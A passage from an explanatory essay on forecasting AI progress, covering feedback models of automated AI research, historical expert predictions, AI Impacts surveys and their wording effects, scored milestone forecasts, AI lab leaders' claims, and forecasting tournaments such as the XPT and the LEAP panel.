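Feedback can also speed up progress a great deal without sustaining itself. If people and chips keep increasing at a steady rate and the ratio $\lambda/\beta$ stays at 1, feedback in the model eventually multiplies the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by $1/(1-k)$. A gain of 9% per point makes $k$ about 0.56, so progress ends up about 2.3 times as fast as without feedback. If AI has only doubled researchers' productivity, the factor is about 1.4. A faster pace, such as METR found at Anthropic, is therefore not enough to show that the acceleration would continue on its own.

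The feedback could strengthen as AI takes over more of the research. In one test of research decisions, Anthropic's Mythos Preview made better choices than people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models. But bottlenecks such as a shortage of chips could limit the feedback. About 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work besides final training runs, and even a million AI researchers would have to wait for chips to test their ideas.

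AI may also speed up only some parts of AI development. Suppose training has two necessary steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that step's compute to zero, overall efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", and think progress is more likely to accelerate in narrow skills that computers can easily check, such as coding and mathematics, than in broader ones. AI could then improve its own algorithms very quickly while making slow progress on office work that depends on judgment.

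In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) include feedback through the wider economy, where higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, they assume that AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. The six years begin only when that automation is in place, so the result isn't a forecast for 2032. Software research isn't fully automated today, so the result is also consistent with the estimate that feedback is currently too weak.

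### What a model gives even if its date is wrong

Crox could replace Cotra's and Davidson's growth rates and calculate a new date because they had written down their assumptions, which would have been impossible if they had only said "around 2050". The models also show which measurements would help most. For Cunningham and colleagues, the most uncertain input is how much a more capable model adds to research. AI companies could help measure this by publishing how much they spend on staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

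Sarma and colleagues want independent institutions to test the assumptions of these models as thoroughly as researchers test climate and economic models, and to compare the models' predictions with what happens. Researchers can check several of the inputs every year, long before anyone knows whether the predicted date was right.

Forecasters can also use a model to answer conditional questions that they can't answer with a trend line. Suppose effective compute starts at $10^{26}$ FLOP in 2025, with raw compute growing 3.6-fold and algorithmic efficiency tripling each year. Developers then reach $10^{36}$ in late 2034. If raw compute stops growing in 2030 and algorithms keep improving at the same rate, they reach it in 2040. The real delay would probably be longer, because researchers need compute for experiments and some algorithmic improvements help only in larger models. A planner can use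 this calculation to estimate roughly how much a halt in investment would delay the date, but would need other evidence to estimate the chance of a halt.

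## How well have AI experts predicted milestones?

We can't yet check the dates that causal models give, but the deadlines of many older predictions have passed. Since the 1950s, researchers have been predicting when machines will match people. The research project AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, with nearly the same questions each time.

### The first deadlines

In a 1957 talk written with his colleague Allen Newell, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. No computer beat the world chess champion until 1997. In 1957 chess programs were too new to show the trend that later made an accurate forecast possible. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in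 1985 they were still far from being able to.

Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that within a generation researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence. If a generation is 25 or 30 years, he was wrong too, though "substantially" leaves some room for argument. In 1970 an article in *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky disputed the quotation, but people still repeat it.

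The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus expected such predictions to fail. In a 1965 paper for RAND and in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, he argued that people rely on bodily skills and a sense of what matters in a situation, which programmers can't turn into explicit rules. He was right that the predictions would miss their deadlines and that such rules are hard to write. But language models later learned many of these skills from data, so his argument doesn't apply to every way of building AI. He also gave no dates, which makes his predictions hard to score. In 1965 he wrote that no program could play even amateur chess, and two years later a program beat him. He replied that he had been describing only the programs of the time.

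Simon and Minsky may not have been typical of their field. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reproduces a poll from about 1972 in which the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would reach adult human intelligence. Only 1% chose ten years, 17% chose twenty, 19% chose fifty, and 25% chose more than fifty. (The published figures add up to only 62%.) The first three groups were too optimistic, but those who chose more than fifty years may still be right.

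### Ninety-five predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) looked at predictions more systematically in *How We're Predicting AI*, using a database of 257 statements about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, for example by taking the midpoint of a range.

The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between experts were common. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, which accounted for 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). A popular explanation is that twenty years is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem important but far enough away that nobody will check the prediction during the researcher's career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that experts expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying.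 They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

They concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, and from 15 earlier predictions that had already failed. This became the study's best-known finding, but AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) says errors in the analysis put the comparison between experts and non-experts in doubt. It doesn't explain what the errors were. Even without them, the comparison would be weak, because with samples of 62 and 33 the true shares could easily differ by 15 percentage points. Non-experts may also get their dates from experts, in which case similar answers would be little evidence of how much the experts know.

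The comparison with failed predictions is also flawed because the list of failures was bound to consist mostly of short-range predictions. A prediction could only have failed by 2012 if its date had passed by then, so a 1980 prediction that AI was fifty years away couldn't be on the list.

Armstrong and Sotala make a stronger argument that doesn't depend on the database. Research on expertise suggests that people become good at judgments when they make them often and quickly learn whether they were right. Weather forecasters get this feedback every day, while a researcher who predicts human-level AI may never get it. By this reasoning, researchers could be more reliable about the next few years than about distant dates, but only if they check their short-term predictions.

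### Surveys and who answers them

Public predictions come from people who chose to make them. A survey can also reach researchers who would not otherwise give a date, but its results still depend on who is invited and who replies. Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked when the chance of a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human" would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. This is an easier standard than AI Impacts' later definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task.

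| Group | Replies | Response rate | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The overall median year for a 50% chance is 2040, the same as the median for the AGI conference group, whose members had the most faith in the project. They supplied 42% of the replies because they were the most willing to answer. The average of the four group medians is 2047.

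An earlier poll that Müller and Bostrom also report had very different results. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 41% of 123 participants said machines would take more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. That standard is higher, so the polls aren't directly comparable, but the Dartmouth audience was clearly not overoptimistic.

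AI Impacts avoids some of these problems by inviting everyone who published at leading AI venues in a given year. The first two surveys covered the conferences NeurIPS and ICML, and the team then expanded to six venues.

| Survey | Venues | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2 | about 740 | about 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
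| December 2024 | 6 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for HLMI hardly changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. The release of ChatGPT between the last two surveys probably explains much of that change, although the 2023 survey also invited a wider group of people, which makes the comparison less exact. Most of the respondents were also new each time. Only 45 of the roughly 740 people who answered in 2022 had taken part in 2016.

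The response rate was 21% in 2016, 17% in 2022 and 10% in the latest survey, for which the team wrote to 19,874 addresses. A low response rate doesn't necessarily bias the result, and in 2023 most of the groups the team compared replied at similar rates. But the team could only compare characteristics it knew for everyone it invited, such as where they work, so it couldn't check whether people who expect AGI soon were more or less likely to reply.

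According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks the latest survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the six venues. This could affect the results considerably. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and found that academics were more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth in AI capabilities. Company researchers see unreleased models, which may make them better informed. But they have also chosen to work for companies trying to build AGI, and many own shares, so they may be more optimistic for other reasons. A survey can't show which explanation is right.

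The latest results were also old when they appeared. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. If METR's time horizon doubles every 207 days, it doubled about three times in that period.

### How the wording changes the answer

The two columns of dates in the table above can't both be right. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. Full automation should therefore become feasible no later than HLMI, but researchers in every survey put it at least 56 years later.

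The order of the questions may contribute to this, because respondents were asked about all occupations after a list of specific ones. Someone who has just thought about particular jobs may more easily imagine one that machines will take a very long time to learn, whereas "every task" brings no particular obstacle to mind. Support theory predicts this kind of effect.

Experts also give inconsistent forecasts for the same event when the form of the question changes. In 2016 AI Impacts asked some researchers how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 50% chance of existing. The median answer was 40 years. It asked others for the probability of HLMI within 40 years, and the median answer was 30%.

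The use of medians can't explain this. Anyone who expects a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years or less must also give it at least a 50% probability within 40 years. If half the respondents do so, the median probability must be at least 50%. The gap is also large in years. If the chance of HLMI were the same every year, a 30% probability over 40 years would put the 50% point about 78 years away. The published date of 2061 combines both kinds of answer.

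The way a question was asked also affected forecasts of narrower milestones. Researchers said ten years when asked how soon AI would have a 50% chance of producing a top-forty song, but gave a 27.5% chance when asked how likely it was within ten years. AI Impacts found that asking for a probability led to later forecasts for most tasks and occupations. Levermore (2023) checked ten of the tasks and found this effect in five, no difference in three and the opposite in two.

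Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, suggests that many respondents had never thought about these questions and made up an answer on the spot. A computer scientist who works on image recognition or robot arms has no particular reason to have worked out when machines will do every job. Surveying more people reduces the effect of random mistakes, which tend to cancel out, but not the effect of wording that pushes everyone in the same direction. A median from 2,778 respondents can therefore have very little random error and still change by decades if the question is worded differently.

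The trend across surveys is more reliable than any single date, because the wording of the questions has stayed nearly the same. Between 2022 and 2024, the median moved about 18 years earlier for HLMI and 66 years earlier for full automation. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting a range instead of a median year, and combines the two questions to get a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A range is less misleading than a single year, but combining the questions treats the gap between their answers as ordinary uncertainty about the future.

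### Scoring the 2016 milestones

The 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry, transcribing speech and beating the best StarCraft players. Levermore scored these forecasts in February 2023, about six and a half years later. The survey asked what a laboratory could build within a year, not what it had already built, so he allowed an extra year. He checked whether, by 2023, AI had publicly performed the tasks that researchers expected within five and a half years.

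Levermore grouped the milestones by the probability the median researcher had given them. His estimates and judgments give these totals:

| Chance within 5.5 years | Milestones | Expected to happen | Happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 3.9 | 6 |
| 50% to 89% | 7 | 4.4 | 3 |
| About 90% | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Total | 32 | about 9 | 10 |

The researchers expected AI to reach about nine milestones, and it reached ten. They were less accurate about which ones. AI progressed faster than they expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics.

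The researchers' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, which is better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time, but 50% is a poor guess when most of the milestones haven't arrived. Giving every milestone a 31% chance, the share that happened, would also have scored about 0.21. Nobody could have known that share in 2016, but the comparison shows that most of the researchers' success came from judging the overall pace of progress.

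The experts had some ability to tell the milestones apart. Levermore randomly shuffled their forecasts among the milestones once and got a score of 0.31. The average over all possible shuffles would be about 0.27, which is still clearly worse than the experts' actual score of 0.21.

Levermore also multiplied the time until every forecast date by 1.5, which raised the score to about 0.27, and divided it by 1.5, which raised the score to 0.29. He takes this as a small reason to trust the researchers' dates over much earlier or later ones. However, the test is less informative than it looks. People like round numbers, and many of the forecasts were for exactly five years, just inside the limit, so a small delay pushes them over it. Because Levermore rounded each forecast down to 10%, 50% or 90%, that delay can cut a milestone's probability from 50% to 10% at once.

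The score also depends heavily on individual judgments. Alexander thinks AI could write a high-school history essay by 2023, but Levermore disagrees. The researchers had given this milestone a median of seven years, so Levermore scored it as a 10% forecast. Agreeing with Alexander on this milestone alone would have raised the overall score from 0.21 to 0.24, almost as bad as the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. With only 32 milestones and disputed resolutions, a 0.04 advantage over that baseline is weak evidence of forecasting skill.

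### The same questions in 2022

When AI Impacts repeated the questions in the summer of 2022, the forecasts looked much less accurate. Alexander found nine milestones that arrived earlier than the new median dates and none that arrived later. Researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early.

Part of this result was inevitable, because Alexander graded the forecasts in early 2023 and the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no milestone could yet be late. The individual mistakes are stronger evidence. A program called Pluribus had beaten leading poker players in 2019, but researchers in 2022 did not expect AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey ended, reached five more milestones that researchers had expected to take four to ten years.

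Alexander considers whether people assumed that anything on the list must be unsolved. That might explain the poker answer but not the five milestones that ChatGPT reached, because those were unsolved at the time. Researchers may also have interpreted the milestones more strictly than the judges did. For instance, the milestone "Good answers to questions with no definite correct answer" leaves a lot of room for disagreement about what counts as good.

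He suggests that researchers partly choose a delay that sounds right for the difficulty of a task. If a moderately hard problem always sounds about six years away, people asked in 2016 will say 2022, and people asked in 2022 will say 2028. In the six years between the surveys, the expected date for the typical milestone moved later by three years. It wouldn't have moved if people had kept to their original dates, and it would have moved by six years if they had always given the same delay. The 2016 forecasts may have been accurate partly by luck, because six years happened to be about right.

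This explanation fits the answers about HLMI much less well. The forecast wait for a 50% chance of HLMI fell from 45 years in the 2016 survey to about 37 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in December 2024. Researchers may repeat a familiar delay when they see little news, but they quickly abandoned it after ChatGPT was released.

### The milestones in 2026

In the 2016 survey, the median forecast for 15 of the 32 milestones was exactly ten years, or 2026. If the forecasts were well calibrated, seven or eight of those 15 milestones should have arrived by now. By Alexander's count, six had arrived by early 2023, including transcribing speech as well as a person and writing simple Python programs. Two more would make the forecasts well calibrated, and five or six more would suggest the researchers were too cautious. The remaining nine include reading a text aloud so well that listeners can't tell it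 from a human recording, writing a top-forty song, and building robots that can beat the best runners over five kilometres or assemble any Lego set.

The clearest change since 2023 is in mathematics. In 2016, researchers gave AI a 10% chance of proving new theorems good enough for the top journals by 2026, and a 50% chance by 2066. In 2022, they moved the 50% date to 2037. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that AI seems to have solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, and hundreds of other open problems by October. Mathematicians haven't formally validated the Millennium Prize result, and doing so could take years. Even without it, a few of the other results would be enough to meet the milestone if they are correct and important.

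If they are, the 2016 forecast isn't as bad as its median suggests, because it included about a 10% chance of this happening by now. The forecast for the Putnam competition, an exam for university students, looks worse. Researchers gave AI a 10% chance of matching its top competitors by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2051. An AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and a system that can solve open research problems could very probably match the best Putnam competitors too.

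In the December 2024 survey, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. If the September 2026 proof holds up, AI did it less than two years after the survey. That would be one of the largest errors in any of the surveys, even though these researchers had much more recent evidence than those surveyed in 2016.

In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers about some milestones closer to office work. The researchers gave at least a 50% chance that AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028, and at least a 50% chance that it could download and fine-tune a language model without help by then. AI systems now complete about half of METR's software tasks that take people 12 hours, so both milestones have probably become feasible early. Together with the mathematics results, this suggests that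 researchers have lately underestimated AI in areas where a computer can check the answer. This is much weaker evidence about laundry, which the 2016 group expected AI to fold as well as the best humans by about 2021 and which Alexander still counted as unsolved in 2023.

### What laboratory leaders said

The leaders of AI companies see new models months before the public does, but they also raise money on the promise of fast progress. Their predictions are often short and informal, so whether they came true can depend on how a single word is interpreted.

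In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, which meant by September 2025 at the latest. He didn't say whose code he meant or how to measure it. If all program-generated code counts, a simple script that prints millions of useless lines could make the claim true. The forum user jessicata, who collects and grades predictions about AI, dismisses that reading and marks the claim false. She expects AI wrote less than 90% of the code that big technology companies adopted at the time.

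One commenter replied that Amodei had been talking about jobs, so he probably meant 90% of economically useful code. Another cited an evaluation that found the claim untrue even at Anthropic. Anthropic may not be the most generous test, because AI may write a larger share of the code at companies that produce routine software. But Amodei was wrong about the date on every interpretation that makes the claim interesting. Nobody in the discussion offered evidence that AI was writing 90% of the code in any large part of the industry by September 2025.

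The website AI Forecast Ledger, in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), also marks Amodei's claim as missed, along with Sam Altman's claim that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Altman, who runs OpenAI, had written only that this "may" happen. Taken literally, his claim couldn't have been wrong, so it wouldn't have deserved credit if agents had joined the workforce. Elon Musk made a bolder claim in 2024, that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human the following year. jessicata grades it mostly false, because by the end of 2025 AI was better than people at some things and much worse at others. Musk called this only probable, so one miss doesn't show that his forecasts are bad in general.

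Optimists have also been right. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said AI-based "world-class mathematicians" were likely within a year. The AI critic Gary Marcus called this "pure fantasy". If the results reported in September and October 2026 are correct, Schmidt was off by a few months at most, while the median researcher was off by decades.

Todd thinks AI company leaders have been only slightly too optimistic over the last 18 months. His rule of thumb is that what they expect in six months takes six to 18 months. Even the slow end of that range, three times the forecast, would be an improvement on Simon and Newell's ten-year chess prediction, which took four times as long as they expected. But the rule is his own impression from a short period of unusually fast progress. He also has some interest in showing that company leaders were right, because he argued in March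 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he says critics accused him of believing company hype.

Several bigger predictions will soon reach their deadlines. Musk said in 2025 that a "digital superintelligence", smarter than any human at anything, would arrive by the end of 2026 "for sure". That is a forecast of 100%, which gets the worst possible Brier score if it is wrong. Altman says AGI will "probably" arrive before the current US presidential term ends in January 2029. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft said that by the end of 2026 AI would basically be able to act over "infinitely long time horizons", which no test could confirm.

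Anthropic's own forecast is more detailed. The company expects systems in late 2026 or early 2027 that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners intellectually in most disciplines and can reason on their own through tasks lasting hours, days or even weeks. A commenter on jessicata's list points out that this does not predict Nobel-level discoveries, which take years of work. A reader who missed this distinction could judge the forecast wrong in 2027 when a careful reader would judge it correct.

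### Which predictions people remember

jessicata found that most of the 2025 predictions she checked had overestimated AI. Todd found that almost everyone had underestimated it. Both can be right, because they looked at different people. jessicata collected notable public statements about the near future, and people who expect nothing special to happen rarely make those. Todd relied mainly on surveys and forecasting panels, in which sceptics have to give a number too.

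An unbiased group of forecasters can look foolish if people remember only its boldest predictions. Suppose 100 researchers predict the date of a milestone, and their guesses are correct on average, with a standard deviation of ten years. If newspapers quote only the ten earliest dates, readers will see predictions that are about 18 years too early on average. If a critic later collects only the most embarrassing quotes from sceptics, the predictions will look too late instead.

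By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had marked only one of five settled forecasts as correct. But it records "the loudest public predictions", so that 20% is weak evidence of how often AI experts are right. People probably remember the 1960s in a similarly selective way. They still quote Simon and Minsky but have almost forgotten Michie's poll, in which a quarter of the answers were longer than fifty years.

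In 2015 AI Impacts estimated the size of these effects. It guessed that voluntary public statements give dates less than a decade earlier than surveys do, and that groups selected for their optimism, such as people who work on AGI, give dates about two decades earlier than others. These were rough judgments, and the second is larger than the gap Müller and Bostrom found, since their AGI conference group gave dates only eight to ten years earlier than the other groups. Selection can also make survey dates too late, if company researchers are better informed and the surveys leave them out.

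A good record on short-term questions may also be weak evidence of being right on long-term ones. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups predicted benchmark scores for 2025 about equally well. Those with later dates did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Many people in the later group agree with the first group about how fast scores will rise but disagree about whether high scores mean that HLMI is close, and more accurate predictions of scores won't settle that. Ege Erdil, for example, has publicly argued that AGI is decades away, and sees benchmarks as a poor guide to how close it is.

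## Have forecasting tournaments done better?

The researchers who answer AI Impacts' surveys gain nothing if the dates they predict turn out to be right. In a forecasting tournament, the organisers score every forecast once the outcome is known, and the most accurate forecasters win money or a place in a public ranking. The organisers decide in advance how each question will be resolved. Participants can usually revise their forecasts as news arrives, and the organisers often combine the latest forecasts into one.

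Prizes help only if people can't win more by exaggerating. Tournaments therefore use scoring rules, such as the Brier score, that reward honest probabilities. But nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in time to reward the forecaster. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that tournaments are poorly suited to forecasting existential risks, because feedback comes slowly and short-term events that can stand in for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

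### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) gives the first results:

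| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams, school to postgraduate) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The MATH and MMLU results were both in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. The forecasters had not expected MATH scores to pass 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that surprisingly fast.

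The MATH error was so large partly because of luck. Google's Minerva model raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%, and the result came out on the day the question resolved. If the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecasters were still wrong to give almost no probability to a jump of this size.

Better forecasters might not have avoided it. Hypermind's website limited how wide a range people could enter, but one experienced participant, Eli Lifland, thought his MATH forecast would very probably have missed even without that limit. Steinhardt had also commissioned a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that the best MATH score in 2026 would exceed Minerva's 2022 score.

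Steinhardt entered his own forecasts for the second round. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023), he reports that he slightly overestimated the MATH result, 69.6%, which fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and underestimated the MMLU result, which fell at the 66th. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, was about as good. The Hypermind forecasters missed badly on MMLU again. In July 2022 their median forecast for the following year was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two published methods could already have achieved 74.2%.

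He concluded that AI experts can forecast benchmarks well if they make formal predictions with something at stake. The year before, he had judged experts mainly from informal conversations. Two questions are too few to establish this, and experts who volunteer a forecast may be better forecasters than those who don't.

The contest also shows why resolution rules need detail. Steinhardt's MATH question didn't allow calculators. Soon after the 2023 deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could run code scored 84.3%, almost 15 points above the official result. Without the rule, people could have argued about whether such a score counted.

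### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that participants went through four stages and had incentives to be accurate and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts. The second incentive could reward good reasoning about questions that nobody can score for decades.

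By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the outcomes of four AI questions:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
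| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but how much better depends on the scoring rule. On the Olympiad question, the Brier score is 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, both close to the worst possible score of 1. Metaculus uses logarithms instead. If an event happens and two forecasters gave it probabilities $p$ and $q$, the first leads the second by

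$$100 \ln\frac{p}{q}$$

points. The experts would lead by 132 points here, as much as someone who gave an event 75% would lead someone who gave it 20%. A logarithmic score is therefore better at showing who took an unlikely event more seriously.

Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting faster progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, but the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate only on AI. Their better AI forecasts may partly reflect a habit of expecting fast progress in their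 own field.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which isn't statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse and would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of participants. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of earlier research, found few studies that test experts against skilled generalists. In the best of them, forecasters and health professionals also performed similarly.

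Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The no-change rule would have failed completely on the Olympiad question, so its good average record doesn't make it a good way to forecast AI.

The institute also found that the correlations between participants' accuracy and their views about long-run risks, such as human extinction by 2100, were all close to zero. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%, though only five domain experts answered.

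### Why groups beat their members

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. The medians may have been slightly more accurate than the no-change rule, but they didn't beat trend extrapolation.

It is easiest to see why combining forecasts helps with an average instead of a median. Suppose three people give an event 10%, 40% and 70%. If it happens, their Brier scores are 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09, an average of 0.42. Their average forecast, 40%, scores 0.36. If the event doesn't happen, the individuals average 0.22 and the combined forecast scores 0.16. The combined forecast is better by 0.06 either way, because for forecasts $p_i$ with average $\bar p$ and outcome $x$,

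$$(\bar p-x)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-x)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-\bar p)^2.$$

The last term measures how much the forecasters disagree. The more they disagree, the more averaging their forecasts improves on picking one forecaster at random. The best individual can still do better than the average, as the third person does if the event happens. Averaging also can't remove a mistake that everyone shares.

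Comparisons between groups can therefore mislead if one side combines its forecasts more effectively. People often claim that superforecasters outperformed intelligence analysts by 30%, but part of that advantage came from how the forecasts were combined. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* calls the claim a misconception, because the comparison used the best combining method in the Good Judgment Project, the research programme that identified superforecasters.

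### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, combines a survey with a tournament. Since June 2025 it has regularly put new questions to more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. According to *Introducing LEAP*, 20 of the panel's 76 industry experts work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the panel includes some of the company researchers that AI Impacts' surveys may miss.

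In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

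Because the experts' 2050 date is conditional, their overall probability of AGI by then is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, rather than 50%. The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, which is around 2057 if the latter rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate because the median answers to separate questions may come from different people. A footnote to the results also describes AGI as exceeding top human performance on most non-physical tasks, which is a different standard from the 90th percentile.

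The panel has already been too cautious about some results for 2026. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% in 2026 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commenting on the results noted that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

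In the spring of 2026 the panel predicted the longest time horizon AI would reach at an 80% success rate by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The longest measured when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Less than three weeks later, before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. That was already above the public's year-end forecast and within 25 minutes of the other two.

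Ajeya Cotra, who built the biological anchors model, had a similar experience. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she recalls that her January forecast of the 50% time horizon looked too conservative by early March. She had also predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. After AI solved dozens of obscure problems, she thought this prediction was clearly wrong, but when she checked, the case was more ambiguous.

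### Metaculus and the moving date of AGI

Metaculus combines thousands of people's forecasts of when AGI will arrive. In its question list of July 2026, the median date was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". These dates are far earlier than the LEAP panel's, but they are for different events. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that Metaculus's definition is too strict, because slow progress in robotics could delay an AI from meeting it, and also too lenient, because an AI could meet it without being able to do most remote jobs.

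The definition doesn't explain the whole difference. In 2022, 33 superforecasters in the XPT, using the same definition as Metaculus, gave AGI only a 25% chance of arriving by 2048. They answered before ChatGPT came out, and many people have since made their forecasts much earlier. People who choose to forecast AGI on Metaculus also seem unusually interested in AI, which may make their median earlier.

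The dates have moved both earlier and later. Some Metaculus medians moved later between 2025 and 2026. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023 − 2026* (2026) describes other forecasters moving their dates later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

A forecast date can also move later without any bad news about AI. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year. Their median date is always about six and a half years away, so it moves one year later with every year that passes without AGI. If the median moves by two or three years in one year, forecasters have probably changed their minds.

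### AI systems as forecasters

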